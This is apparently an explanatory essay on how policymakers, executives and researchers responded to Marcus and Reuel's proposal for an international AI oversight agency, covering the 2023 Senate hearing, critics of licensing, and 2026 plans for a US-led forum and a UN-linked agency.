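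Marcus argued that companies might accept such a body because they would not want to train a separate model for each of about 190 countries, with further versions for Missouri and California. If training a model costs $100 million, 190 versions would cost $19 billion and use a great deal of energy. But companies can often adapt one model to local rules. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, ten days after the essay appeared, by adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data, without having to train a separate model. Common rules would still save companies some legal work, but much less than Marcus suggested.

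Altman then asked to speak and said he wanted to "echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". He thought the United States should act first, but that only a global approach would be effective. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but pointed out that countries had done something similar with the IAEA. He also thought it might work because developers of advanced AI need chips that only a few companies can supply, and the American government has power over those companies. The United States could therefore set standards that other countries would have to work with.

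Altman's answer to Durbin was better than Marcus's, but it gave up the neutrality that Marcus and Reuel wanted. An agency that relied on American control of chips would have authority only while Washington was willing to use that control on its behalf. China would hardly consider it neutral, since the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers seven months earlier. Controlling chips would also do little to prevent most of the harms in the essay, because a manager who asks a chatbot about a job candidate doesn't need to buy chips.

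Altman's later answers narrowed his support. He told Republican Senator Lindsey Graham that the solution "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some controls had global effect. He told Democratic Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could already do. He therefore supported global rules and some form of inspection for future models, but suggested lighter measures for present harms, such as labels on AI-generated images. Marcus wanted checks on current products as well. He told Hirono that AutoGPT frightened him, and that someone outside the company should have to be satisfied that such a tool was secure before its release.

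Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, an agency that could monitor and recall products, and money for research on trustworthy AI. Altman wanted a licensing agency, safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. Neither mentioned an international body, but Kennedy was asking about American law, so they had not necessarily dropped the idea. The Senate heard much more detail about a national regulator than a global one.

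### A national agency or a global one?

The senators were also much keener on a national agency than a global one, as the table shows.

| Senator | On a new American agency | On an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Dick Durbin (Democrat) | Hoped Congress would create one | Saw the need, but asked where it would get its authority |
| Chris Coons (Democrat) | Wanted action at national level, and said existing regulators lacked money and powers | Wanted action at this level too, through a body that could reflect American values |
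| Lindsey Graham (Republican) | Wanted one that could issue licences and take them away | Said that nobody would get this right without dealing with China |
| Peter Welch (Democrat) | Thought one absolutely necessary | Had more confidence in American rules than in international discussions |
| Cory Booker (Democrat) | Pressed IBM to accept one | Thought nobody could stop AI worldwide, and asked Marcus about agencies in general |
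| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Thought Congress might need one, but only with enough money and scientists | Wanted America to lead, and listed the IAEA among regulators with many failures |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Expected the industry to capture it, and preferred lawsuits | Did not discuss one |

Coons came closest to helping Marcus design the agency. He asked which organisation could best bring countries together, and suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as a model. The panel had given countries a shared account of the problem even when they disagreed about what to do. Marcus replied that he was still feeling his way. He thought the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, should be involved, but did not feel qualified to choose a model.

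Coons also wanted the organisation to reflect American values, and complained that China insisted on AI that reinforced the values of its Communist Party. If the agency stayed neutral on what a chatbot may say about the Party, Coons would have little reason to support it, but if it took the American side, China would not join.

Hawley proposed lawsuits as an alternative to any kind of agency. He wanted Congress to let anyone harmed by AI sue its developer in federal court, because he thought regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. This could help the law professor in the essay, who was falsely accused. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade or more. He also said the law was not ready for someone producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Each piece might do too little damage for anyone to sue over it.

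Blumenthal said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around" them if the agencies lacked scientific expertise. Although he was thinking of an American regulator, his warning also applies to a global agency, and it supports Marcus and Reuel's decision to give theirs its own researchers.

No senator at the hearing proposed that the United States join or found an international agency. Congress did not create the national agency either.

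### IBM's alternative

Montgomery opposed the plan for a new regulator. She argued for "precision regulation", meaning laws that apply to particular uses of AI and are strictest for the riskiest. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with AI, and would have to test high-risk systems for bias and publish how they performed. She praised the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, for taking this approach, and thought existing regulators could start immediately.

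Montgomery's position was the only one at the hearing that dealt directly with the essay's example of biased hiring. She said that an employer who discriminates is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. An American candidate would not have to wait for an international agency, but she would still have to find out that the employer had used a chatbot and show that it had treated her unfairly. Marcus and Reuel's auditing tools would help with that.

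Hirono saw a weakness in regulating particular uses of AI. The same chatbot can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so she didn't see how a regulator could sort the uses in advance. Marcus and Reuel had made a similar point about off-label uses. Montgomery's approach works best when a company sells a system for a stated purpose, as IBM mostly does, and less well when the public can use the system for anything.

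Montgomery softened her position during the hearing. Graham was astonished that IBM did not want an agency for such a transformative technology. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she answered "absolutely" and encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate. She did not support an international body.

### The scientists' paper of October 2023

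By the summer, British prime minister Rishi Sunak and UN secretary-general António Guterres had also backed some kind of global agency, as Nabil noted. The most substantial support from scientists came that October in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Marcus wrote within days that their proposal "in many ways" mirrored the Economist essay. He noted that, like his and Altman's testimony, it called for safety reviews before release, audits, licences, international governance and much more money for safety research. He was especially pleased that the scientists thought some problems needed research breakthroughs and would not disappear as AI became more capable, as he had been saying for years.

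The October paper only partly resembles Marcus and Reuel's proposal. It recommends that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would leave much of the research inside the companies. It relies mainly on national institutions with the expertise and power to act quickly, which would then negotiate international agreements. For exceptionally capable future systems, it recommends that governments be ready to license development and even halt it. Marcus and Reuel's essay does not propose these powers. The scientists gave strong support to safety research and inspection, and some to global rules, but they did not call for a neutral non-profit.

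The October paper also covers present harms, such as social injustice and crime, but gives more attention to future systems that people may be unable to control.

### Who opposed it?

The Reason Foundation attacked the essay directly. Most opponents in technology responded instead to later calls for licences and safety regulation, without singling out Marcus and Reuel.

On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he argued that leading AI companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from start-ups and free, open software. Marcus had raised a similar concern at the hearing, telling Welch that an agency could fail by burdening small companies so heavily that only big ones survived. He concluded that regulators needed independent scientists, while Andreessen concluded that companies should build AI as fast as they could. That autumn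 Marcus told his readers not to listen to Andreessen, because of the enormous sums at stake. Andreessen's firm does invest in AI, which is a reason to check his argument but does not show that it is wrong.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued on 10 June in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training powerful models would become cheaper, so governments could not limit it to a few approved developers for long. They also argued that licences would concentrate the market, so a flaw in one widely used model could affect many products at once. This is a strong objection to an agency that controls who may build AI, but a much weaker one to an agency that shares auditing tools, which more developers would need as training became cheaper.

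Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He thought existing systems were far less capable than the warnings implied, and accused companies that wanted regulation of seeking regulatory capture. Meta gave away its models, so licensing requirements could have damaged its strategy. LeCun objected to controls on research, which Marcus and Reuel had not proposed.

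The comparison with the IAEA also had critics. Watson's *IAEA AI model has already failed* responded to OpenAI's call for such a body the month before, but its argument also applies to one of the essay's two models. North Korea is probably the best example for his side. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. However, inspectors had noticed as early as 1992 that its declarations did not match their measurements, and governments still failed to stop it. An AI agency could fail in the same way even if its audits were excellent.

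The general press was sometimes friendlier. In May 2023 the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, compared AI with products that already have a safety regulator and called for an AI agency, preferably an international one. It supported the global part of the idea but took no position on who should run the agency.

### Altman's American-led forum

Altman kept calling for international oversight, and by 2026 he was its most prominent supporter in industry. In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said the world "may need something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, OpenAI supported a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

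On 17 June Altman and other AI executives had lunch with heads of state at the G7 summit in Évian, France. They discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that there had been "a coalescing". Lehane was describing his own company's proposal, and no government had agreed to found the forum.

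Altman described the forum in the Financial Times at the start of July. It would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of the capabilities and dangers of AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that it would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. According to *Global rules for artificial intelligence*, he used aviation standards and the IAEA as models, as Marcus and Reuel had three years earlier.

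Altman's forum gives countries a reason to join, which the essay's agency lacks. A country that wanted advanced AI for its hospitals would have to follow the rules to get it, much as countries accepted IAEA safeguards in return for nuclear technology. But the reward would mostly be American companies' products, so the forum could also win customers for OpenAI. The threat of losing access would be weaker for governments content with a Chinese model. Although Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, a forum led by the United States, which has most of the leading companies, would give that country a large share of the power.

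The forum supports global rules and some independent testing. It leaves out the nonprofit structure, and its focus on advanced models makes it poorly suited to addressing most present harms.

Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois was creating a common baseline, on which the country could build a national standard and then a global framework. He called this "reverse federalism". Marcus and Reuel had treated differing state laws as part of the problem. Lehane's approach can work only if the states keep choosing similar rules and Congress then adopts something like them.

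### The answers to Altman

Some experts wanted to accept the companies' offer and improve it. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, a commentary published on 1 July 2026 by Brookings, a Washington think-tank, recommended that governments and civil society help to set the standards and that someone have the power to enforce them. Under the companies' version, countries would share some oversight duties with the firms they were overseeing. The recommended changes would bring the offer closer to the mix of participants in the Economist essay and add enforcement, which the essay left undecided.

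Chesterman and Hall replied on 6 July, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. They accepted that Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. But they noted that his article did not mention the United Nations, where every country has a seat, including those that will use AI without building it.

Their International Artificial Intelligence Agency would keep a shared body of evidence about AI, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and let countries confidentially exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. It would build on the testing work of the international network of AI safety institutes and open it to poorer countries.

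Of the plans put forward in 2026, this is the closest to Marcus and Reuel's. It combines rules with technical work, does not wait for a treaty, and relies more on expertise than on inspections. The main difference is that Chesterman and Hall address inequality between countries. They worry that a few countries will get most of the benefits while everyone shares the risks, a subject Marcus and Reuel do not raise. Chesterman and Hall also do not say that the agency should be a nonprofit.

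There is no sign that Chesterman and Hall took the idea from the essay. They trace their case to the UN's advisory body on AI, whose final report in 2024 suggested that countries might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious, but did not ask for one immediately. By 2026 Chesterman and Hall thought waiting was the greater danger, and argued that governments that held off until the first AI crisis would already have failed.

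### The White House and the Security Council

Altman's plan depends on the American government, and President Trump has sent mixed signals. He sat next to Altman at the G7 lunch, and in September signed the voluntary accord with six technology companies. But he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. He might accept a forum where America set standards for others, but probably not one that could send inspectors to American companies.

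Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took their case to the United Nations, briefing the Security Council on 23 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The IAEA refers its most serious cases to the Council, so the Council was a natural audience for a proposal to create a similar agency for AI. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so either could block action against its own companies.

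Meanwhile, China was building its own organisation, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes. On technical matters, participants in the summer's meetings generally agreed that the world needed independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes and more data on how AI behaves in real use, though they acknowledged obstacles to collecting that data. Marcus and Reuel had wanted their agency to build tools for this kind of auditing.

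### What the two authors did next

Marcus still wanted both a global agency and a national regulator, as he had at the hearing. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), the demands he urged the public to make included international governance, an American AI agency and research into trustworthy AI. His remark in December 2025 that developers cannot align language models suggests that he still sees a need for a different kind of AI.

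Reuel turned mostly to the technical side of the proposal. After the position paper on the gap between AI rules and the tools to apply them, she and several colleagues published *BetterBench* (2024), which checks 24 widely used AI tests against 46 good practices. They found that the tests varied widely in quality, and that most did not report whether their results were statistically significant or make those results easy to reproduce.
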